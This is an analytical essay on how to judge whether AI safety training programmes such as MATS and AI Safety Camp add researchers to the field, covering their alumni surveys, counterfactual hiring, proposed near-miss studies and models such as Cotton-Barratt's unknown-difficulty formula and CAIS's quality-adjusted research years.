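The Alignment Forum was selective long before chatbots were widely used. An interpretability researcher partway through a PhD applied for membership twice in 2020 and never heard back, according to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The following year, the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* promised non-members a decision on each submission within three days, with at least a sentence explaining any rejection. It also said that keeping standards high would mean missing some good work. The FAQ has no rule about AI-generated text, but non-members'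 submissions also go to LessWrong, which the same team runs, so new authors presumably face LessWrong's screening too.

### Do the best candidates stand out?

Some selectors think they can recognise the best people. One who has rated hundreds of applicants to AI safety courses says a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its top three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. The same person can't remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted turning out to be in the top tenth.

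That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ten cohorts of 15 would include about 15 people from the bottom tenth. If the ratings were meaningless, each of them would have a 10 per cent chance of finishing in the top tenth, so there would be a 21 per cent chance that none of them did. The selector also never saw how the rejected applicants would have done. Still, the claim is compatible with Chan's. In the rating example above, a gap of 3 is very informative, while a gap of 0.2 is almost worthless, so selectors could be right about the applicants they rate highest and still be guessing about those near the cutoff.

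A member of MATS's staff has tentatively suggested having a panel of experts judge the research that fellows produce by the end of the programme. The panel could compare all the fellows' work by the same standard, whereas each mentor knows only a few fellows well. But it would see only one project per fellow, so luck with the project and mentor would affect every judge's rating. If ability, this luck and each judge's own error are independent and have equal variance, the average rating from a panel of six would have a correlation of 0.68 with ability. Averaging the ratings of three projects with different mentors, each rated by one person, would give 0.77. A fellow who stays on for another 6 to 12 months may have time for a second project, preferably with a different mentor.

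## Do training programmes produce research that would not have happened anyway?

A funder of a training programme needs to know what its participants would have done without it. Suppose that 80 of a fellowship's 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have entered the field anyway, at most 30 are there because of the programme. If employers would have filled 20 of those 30 posts with equally good people, the field has gained only 10 researchers, or a few more if the people who missed out on those posts found other safety work.

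Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, sets out a two-part test. A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and the post would not have gone to someone just as good. Both conditions are matters of degree. Someone who would have joined a year later still contributes an extra year of work, and an employer whose second choice was 90 per cent as good still gains something by hiring the first.

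### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters is a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the organisations she studied. She looked for published evidence of results from 17 of them, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. She used AI to gather the figures and checked each one against the live page.

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had decided before a cohort started how it would measure success. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two stated the limitations of their headline figures, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on participants' opinions. By her count, at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

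BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme, says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it gives this figure only in its recruitment posts.

Thomas-Walters noticed that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which she says runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to. If he is right, funders could get more evidence by asking programmes for it.

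ML4Good, which runs short courses, was not in the audit but responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. It gave its response rate, tried to estimate results for people who hadn't answered, and reported a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort.

Some details of the audit are out of date or too general. Thomas-Walters puts MATS cohorts at 60 fellows, but they now have about 120. She writes that every programme rejects a large majority of applicants, but one alumnus of AI Safety Camp remembers it accepting about 80 per cent in 2018. Her main finding still seems to apply to MATS. MATS (2026) analysed applications from five cohorts together with mentors' evaluations, publications and an alumni survey, but the data it lists include no follow-up of rejected applicants.

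### Would someone else have filled the post?

None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second half of the test, which requires asking employers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering.

People who know the job market disagree about how hard the posts are to fill. Hazell (2025), then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that organisations regularly asked him to suggest candidates and that he often had fewer names than he would have liked. Weronika Żurek's review, which Thomas-Walters cites, suggests that the field mostly lacks senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers. Żurek estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is more than three times the field's roughly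 620 technical staff in 2025, so the field's greatest shortage is probably not of junior researchers.

Even when a job attracts many applicants, the runner-up may be weaker than the person hired. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post, and a hiring manager said that at least 20 people in each round looked immediately qualified. But another organisation found that some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied.

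Even a programme that adds nobody to the field can save employers time by finding good candidates for them. Thomas-Walters accepts that this is a real benefit. But it is much smaller than the benefit of adding a researcher, and a funder could estimate it by asking employers what their own search would have cost.

The second question matters less for people who start organisations, because they create posts instead of competing for them. It also matters less if programmes train the senior people the field lacks. Kidd says several MATS mentors credit the programme with helping them learn to lead research. A few years after taking a post that another newcomer could have filled, someone may supervise five people who would otherwise have had no mentor.

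### What MATS alumni report

Around the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, independently or for an organisation, and 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post.

MATS also reports that 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure must leave out respondents who hadn't published, since only 68 per cent had. It therefore represents about 38 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. The share of all alumni for whom MATS made this difference is 24 per cent if it includes nobody who didn't respond, and 53 per cent if the others were just like the respondents.

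"Possibly" is also a weak answer, since an alumnus who saw a 20 per cent chance that the paper wouldn't have existed without MATS could honestly choose it. MATS combined the two answers, so a reader can't tell how many people were more confident. Only 10 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said one to six months.

Thomas-Walters thinks the most important result is that 30 per cent of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. She thinks such motivated people were the most likely to enter alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That is plausible, but people might also give up the money because they expect to learn a lot. Both explanations fit the answer, which shows only that these respondents valued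 the programme highly.

Some alumni made stronger claims. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. This is better evidence than a ticked box, because a founder can explain in detail how the organisation came about. But AI Safety Camp's organisers count two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary. If so, each can truthfully claim that Apollo would not exist without it, and a funder who adds the two claims together will count the organisation twice.

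Many researchers go through several training programmes. One took an introductory course while at AI Safety Camp, then did two rounds of MATS, and then got a grant to work independently. Each of these programmes, and the fund that gave the grant, could list him as a success.

### Later data from MATS

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their opinions about the programme's influence are not a controlled estimate of that influence.

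When alumni explained how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills benefit the field whoever gets the job, but a stronger CV or a reference helps one candidate get a job over another, which benefits the field only if the employer would otherwise have chosen a weaker candidate.

The respondents may not have been very unusual, at least in how much they published. In cohorts 5.0 to 7.1, about 49 of the 63 respondents (78 per cent) reported a publication. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a separate record of fellows' papers, in which 146 of 199 people in the same cohorts (73 per cent) have at least one publication. The similar figures are mildly reassuring, though the two sources may count different things as publications.

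In the same analysis, MATS examined whether it could have predicted from the application forms who would publish. It used a statistical model based on information such as education and a coding test. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, the model picked the one who published 72 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same small groups used to fit it, so the model would do worse on new applicants. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications.

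Fellows who publish after MATS tend to be people who already looked likely to publish. MATS could still have helped all of them, since a programme that doubled everybody's output would leave the strong applicants ahead. But the fellows' publication rate depends on both the abilities and advantages they arrived with and what they gained from the programme, and data on fellows alone can't separate the two.

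### Tracing 101 people from AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess their programme. Two of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. (Both also rated research in Sempere's first experiment.) Sam Holton investigated independently, although the two directors and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

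Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimated how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. They traced the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related subject, they were left with eight, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

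They also surveyed participants from every camp. Twenty-four of 249 people replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6 per cent. Holton estimated the rate at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence.

They estimated the cost per new researcher by assuming 100 participants a year and using the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The first two rows of the table are their estimates, and the last row applies the pessimistic survey figure to the same budgets.

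| Participants who become new researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

Arb Research's summary gives a range of $12,000 to $30,000, which omits the lowest and highest of its four estimates because it pairs the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high one. This pairing is reasonable if a better-funded camp changes more careers, but the assessment has no data on whether it does.

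The estimate of eight people is also uncertain because Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group. They acknowledge that applicants are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field by another route. But their method also gives the camp no credit for improving the work of anyone who had published before. Holton had expected to find almost no real career changes and was surprised by how many clear examples there were.

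A participant needed only one later publication to count as a new researcher. Holton and Yagudin didn't try to judge how good the research was, because they thought this too difficult. They named Fabien Roger, who went on to work at Redwood Research, as typical of the eight. If the value of research is heavy-tailed, the result depends much more on who these people were than on whether there were eight or six of them.

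### Kidd's objections to the assessment

Holton and Yagudin tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher for about $40,000 was slightly better than funding an existing one for a year at about $80,000. Kidd thought this comparison was misleading because today's newcomers are the people funders will support next year. He believed that a lack of training and mentors limited the number of safety researchers more than a lack of money did. Holton agreed that programmes for people at different stages support one another, so their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable.

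Kidd mainly objected to counting only people who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. He said much of MATS's value came from helping people who might have become safety researchers anyway to become competent sooner. Arb's method would not count this benefit. It also left out the value of teaching people to lead research, which Kidd considered the field's scarcest skill. Holton replied that, to be conservative, he and Yagudin had treated effects they couldn't measure as negligible.

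Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, disagreed with Kidd that programmes form a pipeline, each passing people to the next. One team leader returned the next year as an ordinary participant to lend their expertise, and some people with established careers join to try safety research on the side. If she is right, the number of beginners the camp turns into researchers measures only part of what it does.

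The result may not apply to other camps, either. Leech said the camp mainly gave him the confidence to try, and he guessed that this worked 20 times better in person. Holton chose the online camps because they were similar to one another and had run long enough ago to have results, so the figures may understate what an in-person camp can do.

### Comparing near-miss applicants

To find out what participants would have done otherwise, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with roughly equal applicants who just missed out, as Bol and colleagues did for Dutch research grants. Her main measure of success would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and her second would be publications. An evaluator could look up most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without depending on who answers a survey. Programmes already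 have the admission scores, but would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use them this way.

A programme could also run the comparison privately and publish the result only if it looked good. To prevent this, one critic recommended that programmes announce which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them before anyone sees the data. The people who look up the applicants' careers should also not know who got in.

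The groups near the cutoff are small. Suppose half of the near-miss applicants end up in AI safety, and a programme raises the share to 70 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 90 people in each group to detect the difference. If each cohort has ten people just above the cutoff and ten just below, the evaluator would need nine cohorts. If the programme raises the share to only 60 per cent, the evaluator would need about 385 people in each group, or 39 cohorts.

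Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from many programmes. If all 17 contributed ten people to each side of the comparison, three cohorts each would be enough to detect the smaller effect. The result would be an average, so it could hide the difference between a very good programme and a useless one.

MATS would be a difficult case because it has no single cutoff. In summer 2026 it scored applicants to its main research track centrally and let about 600 people apply to individual mentors, who then ranked them. It made about 120 offers. Someone who barely made the 600 probably had little chance of an offer, so an evaluator would learn almost nothing about the fellowship by comparing people on either side of that line. The evaluator would have to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person on that mentor's waiting list.

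Many rejected applicants will try again or go elsewhere. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If near-miss applicants join a similar programme six months later, comparing them with those admitted will show only a small effect. That estimate is right for a funder deciding whether to support one more programme, since applicants do have those alternatives, but it would underestimate what the field would lose if every programme closed.

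The comparison could also make a programme look better than it is. Suppose ten people get in, ten just miss out, and all 20 apply for the same ten AI safety jobs. Without the programme, each group would have got five. With it, the fellows get seven and the others get three, perhaps because employers recognise the programme's name. The evaluator finds a gap of 40 percentage points, although the number of people working in AI safety hasn't changed.

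### Do the strongest fellows gain the most?

A near-miss comparison measures the effect on people at the cutoff, who may not be the people who matter most. Critics of the proposal pointed out that a few participants may produce most of a programme's value. The selector who runs cohorts of 15 mainly for the top three said the study would never compare one of those three with someone equally good who stayed out.

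Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded anyway. They may do the most good in total but owe little of it to the programme, so the programme's effect may be largest on applicants near the cutoff. She accepts that her comparison wouldn't show whether a programme should exist, but it would help with the more common decision of whether to take 70 people instead of 60.

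Suppose a star fellow produces 100 units of value a year and would have entered the field anyway. If the programme gets the star there three months sooner, it adds 25 units. It adds the same amount by training a fellow at the cutoff who would otherwise never have joined, and who produces 5 units a year for five years. If the star instead arrives a year sooner, the programme adds 100 units, four times as much as it adds with the fellow at the cutoff.

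The disagreement is therefore partly about how much better the best people are and partly about how long they would have taken without help. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring the time until someone's first job in the field, so that the comparison captures people who enter the field sooner as well as those who change career. This would help for applicants near the cutoff, but it wouldn't show whether the strongest applicants speed up by the same amount.

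A lottery could answer that question. One critic with a background in global health proposed that MATS admit people at random from its best applicants for a single round. If 200 people qualified and 100 got in, the groups would be large enough to detect the 20-point difference in the earlier example. He thought this a little unfair on the best applicants. Another commenter suggested giving qualified applicants who weren't admitted a certificate saying they had qualified, which might reduce the harm to their careers. If employers treated the certificate as equal to the fellowship, the lottery would also show what the programme adds beyond its prestige.

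### The case against waiting for a study

Kidd responded to the proposal for a lottery by saying that AI may match human abilities in all areas within only a few years, so every cohort matters. The most valuable results of MATS, such as new organisations and important research, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear. By then the field will have changed, and a cohort of slightly worse fellows will have taken up the best mentors' time.

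Kidd also said that mentors, rather than MATS itself, choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the best people they can find. He described them as the programme's main clients and said good mentors were much scarcer than good fellows. Some might leave if MATS told them to accept fellows chosen by lottery.

These are serious objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Such a study wouldn't change any admission decision or require mentors to take people they hadn't chosen. The evaluators wouldn't have to wait for results either, because people who applied in 2023 have already had about three years to find jobs and publish. If time is short, it also matters more that programmes spend it on things that work.

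Kidd asked what anyone would do differently after seeing the results. His critic answered that a study might show that a programme helps people get more jobs but not better ones, or that fewer of them end up making AI more capable instead of safer. MATS could change its training in response. A funder could also compare the programme with other uses of the money, but only if those had been studied as carefully.

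### Could the funder's private reviews be better?

Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had done several very detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS. He thought these might be more reliable than an independent study. Judging a safety programme takes a detailed understanding of the research, and Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who have it. An outsider who counted papers and jobs could miss, for instance, that experts disagree about whether RLHF reduced risk at all.

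His critics replied that understanding AI safety is different from knowing how to measure what a programme caused. A grantmaker tries to choose the best of the available grants, which doesn't always require estimating what would have happened otherwise. One critic compared Coefficient Giving with GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities. GiveWell relies on specialists to measure whether a treatment works and uses their results to compare charities.

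Outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving's reviews deal with this problem. The reviews may include the comparison Thomas-Walters wants, or rest on interviews with satisfied alumni. If Coefficient Giving published them, even with private details removed, other funders could check the reasoning and programmes could learn from it. Kidd later said that an independent study by a capable team would obviously be better than an internal one, but that such people were very hard to hire. He said he would fund a GiveWell for AI safety himself if he didn't have a conflict of interest.

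### Placements or published work?

Funders also disagree about what to count once participants have left. A commenter on Hazell's essay argued that public work is a poor guide to the success of almost any talent programme, and preferred to look at where participants end up shortly afterwards and at a subjective judgement of how good they are. The commenter cited Horizon, whose fellowship places people in policy work, much of which never becomes public.

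Michael Dickens replied that he didn't doubt Horizon's fellows were talented or got important positions. He worried that they might not use those positions to reduce the risk from AI, and thought their public work was better evidence of whether they would. Another commenter thought recruiting people for Anthropic was harmful. If she is right, a programme that places people there could do harm even with an excellent placement rate.

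Published work deserves more weight in judging a research programme than in judging Horizon, because a funder can read a paper and form an opinion of it. MATS has also had alumni grade fellows' research plans, and the median score in its winter 2023–24 cohort was 76 out of 100. A placement is based on more information about the person, since the employer has usually interviewed and tested them, but it shows only that the employer expected good work.

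Both measures reward programmes for choosing people who would have done well anyway. Coefficient Giving has judged some career programmes, across several causes, by how many people they could move into high-impact work per dollar. If a funder counts every such move, a programme can improve its score by admitting people who are already about to get a job in the field. Kidd says MATS picks the strongest applicants to get them into safety careers as fast as possible. That may well be the best policy, but a programme that aimed only for a high placement rate would choose the same people.

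## What is one more piece of safety work worth?

A funder who knew exactly how much good a training programme had done would still not know how much good another $100,000 would do. Suppose a fund has given five projects $100,000 each, and the projects lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 40, 20, 10, 6 and 4 in a billion, an average of 16. If the fund picked the most promising projects first, the next one might lower the chance by only 3 in a billion. A donor who relied on the average would then expect about five times the actual benefit.

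The average is also misleading when someone else would have done the same work later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote about research prioritisation while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that average value would be the right figure only if research not done now could never be done. Usually someone does it later, so extra work today mostly produces the result sooner, as it did with the lie-detecting probe.

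### What happens to the runner-up?

The same problem arises when an organisation hires someone. Suppose a safety organisation has one post and two good candidates, and a typical good researcher's work counts as 1.0. The first choice would contribute 1.0 if hired and nothing to safety elsewhere. The runner-up would contribute 0.9 if hired, or 0.3 in another safety job.

| | The first choice gets the post | The runner-up gets the post |
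|---|---|---|
| First choice contributes | 1.0 | 0 |
| Runner-up contributes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Hiring the first choice therefore adds 0.4 of a researcher, not 1. Of that, 0.1 comes from the first choice being better at the job and 0.3 from the runner-up doing something useful elsewhere.

The answer depends on what each person would do otherwise. If the first choice would have done safety work worth 0.7 at a university, the total without the hire is 1.6, and hiring them leaves the field worse off by 0.3. The runner-up may also take their other job from a third person. If that person would have contributed 0.25 in the job and contributes nothing outside the field, the gain from the original hire falls from 0.4 to 0.15.

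An organisation might instead leave the post empty if its first choice turned it down. The runner-up then works elsewhere in either case, so the hire adds the full 1.0. In interviews with people trying to enter AI safety and people who recruit for it, some described posts that stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications, and organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. Most of the interviewees were applicants who had responded to an earlier article about hiring, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

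A new researcher also takes up other people's time. If a mentor does as much good in a year as five typical newcomers, and each newcomer needs a tenth of the mentor's working year, then a newcomer has to do half as much good as a typical one to make up for the mentor's lost research. One who does only 40% as much in the first year reduces the total good done that year, although they may make up for it later.

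### Problems of unknown difficulty

To value one more year of research, a funder needs a rough idea of how much more work the problem needs. Nobody knows this for alignment. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt tries to use that uncertainty to estimate the value of more work. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D, the total effort at which people solve it, and that effort short of D achieves nothing. He focuses on problems where we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. As a rough test for such problems, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulties should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing D.

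A simple way to represent this is to say that D is *log-uniform* between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, meaning that it is equally likely to fall in any doubling of effort within those bounds. The chance that people will have solved the problem by the time total effort reaches z is then

P(z) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as much to this chance as going from 100,000 to 200,000. The second doubling takes a hundred times as much work, so each year of work in it adds a hundredth as much. Differentiating the formula gives the value of one more unit of effort:

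extra chance of success ≈ 1 / (z ln(b/a))

Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment will take between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and people have already put in 5,000. This estimate passes Cotton-Barratt's test if each of the four tenfold ranges has a 25 per cent chance of containing the required total, D. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so one more researcher-year raises the chance of success by 1/(5,000 × 9.2), which is about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 46,000.

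That was the right figure before the work started. Under these assumptions, there was a 42 per cent chance that 5,000 researcher-years would be enough, and they evidently weren't. Once we rule out difficulties of 5,000 researcher-years or less, the remaining ones become more likely, and the formula changes to 1/(z ln(b/z)). One more year is now worth about 0.0038 percentage points.

The table shows how the results change with different guesses. The last two columns give the extra chance of success from one more researcher-year, in percentage points.

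| Lower bound | Upper bound | Effort so far | Before any work | Knowing the problem is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0043 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

The lower bound doesn't affect the answer once we know that the problem is still unsolved. Making the upper bound a hundred times higher only halves the answer, because the bound is inside a logarithm. The upper bound matters more when it is close to the effort so far, as in the fourth row, but somebody who believes that bound thinks that success is at most one doubling of effort away, so they are hardly ignorant about the problem's difficulty. The amount of work people have already done matters much more than the bounds, and a funder can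 at least estimate it from the size of the field.

### From a chance of success to a value

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses this model to put a value on money. If a field spends R dollars a year, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If the solution is worth B a year, and there is a probability p of finding it by the time total spending has grown from z to y, then each dollar is worth about

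p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

He uses fusion as an example. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Each extra dollar is then worth 0.5 × 1,000/(5 × 4.6), or about $22.

The formula gives precise meanings to the criteria Coefficient Giving uses to choose causes. B is importance, 1/R is neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) is tractability. Neglectedness has a large effect. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are expected to grow to 2.5 times their previous level in 2026. If the whole field's spending grew that much in a year and nothing else changed, an extra dollar would do only 40 per cent as much good as before.

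Cotton-Barratt also assumes that other funders won't react to the extra money, which is doubtful in a field dominated by one funder, Coefficient Giving. If a donor pays for a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, the donation mainly frees Coefficient Giving's money for something else. It is then worth about as much as Coefficient Giving's next-best grant, however good the project is.

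### What the model leaves out

Fusion will be useful whenever it arrives, but a way to control dangerous AI systems is needed before those systems arrive. The chance of success therefore depends on the total work done by that deadline. If that total would otherwise be 20,000 researcher-years, an extra year of work today raises it to 20,001. In the first row of the table, this adds only 0.0009 percentage points to the chance of success in time, a quarter of the earlier figure. If the total would be only 6,000, the extra year adds 0.0031 points. A closer deadline makes success less likely overall, but each extra year of work adds more to the chance because less work will have been done by then.

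The model also treats alignment as one problem. If making AI safe requires solving two problems, and the second has a 30 per cent chance of being solved, progress on the first is worth 30 per cent as much. If solving either problem would be enough, progress on the first is worth 70 per cent as much, because it matters only when the second isn't solved.

The formula also cannot give a negative answer. Suppose that a solution would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. An extra researcher-year that raises the chance of success by 0.0038 percentage points then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.8 in a million. But if the same research makes AI more capable and adds 5 in a million to the risk, it does more harm than good. The harm from a single project can easily be as large as the benefit, since the benefit is so small.

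Sometimes people know enough about a problem to improve on an estimate made from ignorance. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't get one to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. Parts of safety research may have similarly steady returns. If a company needs 500 tests of a model and each takes a week, the 400th week of work is worth about as much as the 40th.

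### Does a whole field have diminishing returns?

AI safety researchers work on many problems, some much easier than others. Cotton-Barratt argues that fields like this tend to have logarithmic returns, because people do the easy and valuable things first. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a steady rate. He finds this pattern in annual American drug approvals, which have stayed roughly level although research spending has grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached the same conclusion in 1978 by counting first-rate discoveries in science.

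The evidence is suggestive at best. Drug approvals may have stayed level for other reasons, such as stricter regulation. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that the low-hanging fruit argument largely assumes its conclusion, because it only works if the value of different lines of research varies over many orders of magnitude.

Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns at the start of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new fields. The difference matters for AI safety because the field is young and growing quickly. If it becomes four times as large, one more researcher will be worth a quarter as much as before if returns are logarithmic, but half as much if they follow the square root.

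### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and runs courses, published a model for comparing programmes that bring people into the field. The model measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) and avoids estimating the chance of catastrophe. One QARY is a year of full-time research (2,000 hours) done now by a research scientist who has average ability for machine learning and is at their most productive. The research must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

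Any other work counts for more or less than this. A professor's hour is worth 10 times a research scientist's, and an engineer's or a PhD student's is worth a tenth. CAIS considers research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and gives some other topics a relevance of zero. For each participant in a programme, the model calculates

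QARYs = job weight × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

over the next 60 years. It does this once with the programme and once without it. The difference between the two is the programme's benefit.

CAIS illustrates this with a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years, starting in two years. Without the programme, they would all work on something irrelevant to safety. If nothing else matters, each participant adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the programme produces 58 QARYs per $1 million.

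CAIS then applied the model to four real types of programme, adding the assumptions in stages. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each stage.

| Programme | Cost | Cost and number of participants | Adding career prospects and job weights | Adding ability and relevance | Adding productivity, leaving AI and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for school students) | $9 million | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
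| MLSS (a summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The estimate for the stipends rises from 560 to 18,000 and then falls to 340, so a funder who stopped one stage early would get a figure more than 50 times too high. For comparison, CAIS estimated that paying an exceptional scientist to work on trojans for a year would give 170 QARYs per $1 million. It assumed that the scientist had 10 times the average ability, worked on a topic with 10 times the usual relevance, and would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. Multiplying the two factors of 10 gives 100 QARYs for the year, which adjustments for discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The year's work would cost $500,000.

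Programmes for people who were already researchers did far better. CAIS credited a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS with 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. The event would therefore achieve nearly twice as much as a year of the exceptional scientist's work, at about a hundredth of the cost. A conversation there might lead a few professors to change research direction, but the estimate depends on how many would do so and for how long. CAIS described most of its inputs as guesses made after a moment's thought and then adjusted for consistency.

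### Which guesses matter most?

The relevance of different topics matters most. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that someone moves to a topic with a relevance of 100 is worth as much as a 1 per cent chance that they move to one with a relevance of 1,000. CAIS accepts that a programme's estimated benefit could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible opinions about relevance. So measuring research in QARYs doesn't remove the disagreements about value that make safety research hard to judge. Anyone who thinks trojans are a distraction can set their relevance to zero, and the exceptional scientist who studies them then produces zero QARYs.

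CAIS also treats research as 20 per cent less valuable for every year it is delayed, so it values one year of research today the same as six years of research done eight years from now. It argues that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early can influence many who come later. CAIS thinks that if research on the inner workings of AI models had begun a year sooner, the topic might now have 20 per cent more researchers.

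Other people think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models than exist today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent *more* valuable each year would trade a year of research today for less than three months of it in eight years' time. These two people's exchange rates differ by a factor of about 26. The discount rate barely changes the ranking of most student programmes, since they all produce researchers at about the same time. It matters more when a funder compares a school programme with a prize for working scientists.

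CAIS also tested some less controversial assumptions, such as costs and job prospects, and found the results surprisingly stable. But it varied the probabilities of getting a research job by a factor of only 1.33 in either direction, whereas evaluators can be uncertain by a factor of six about how many participants become researchers because of a programme, as the estimates for AI Safety Camp showed.

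The equation also counts all of a participant's work, even if an equally good person would otherwise have filled the same job. It leaves out work by politicians and lobbyists, so a funder can't use it to compare research with policy.

### Research years from AI Safety Camp

Holton made a similar estimate for AI Safety Camp after a reader told him about the CAIS model. He took a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and assumed that each would do ten quality-adjusted years of research:

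10 QARYs / $30,000 = 333 QARYs per $1 million

He thought this was close to CAIS's result for its summer course, but that result was 19. The undergraduate stipends, at 340, are the closest match.

The two figures weren't comparable anyway, because Holton hadn't applied CAIS's discount. When he learned about it, he reduced the ten years to 4.5. He also assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignored the rest, which left about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before people started work would halve that.

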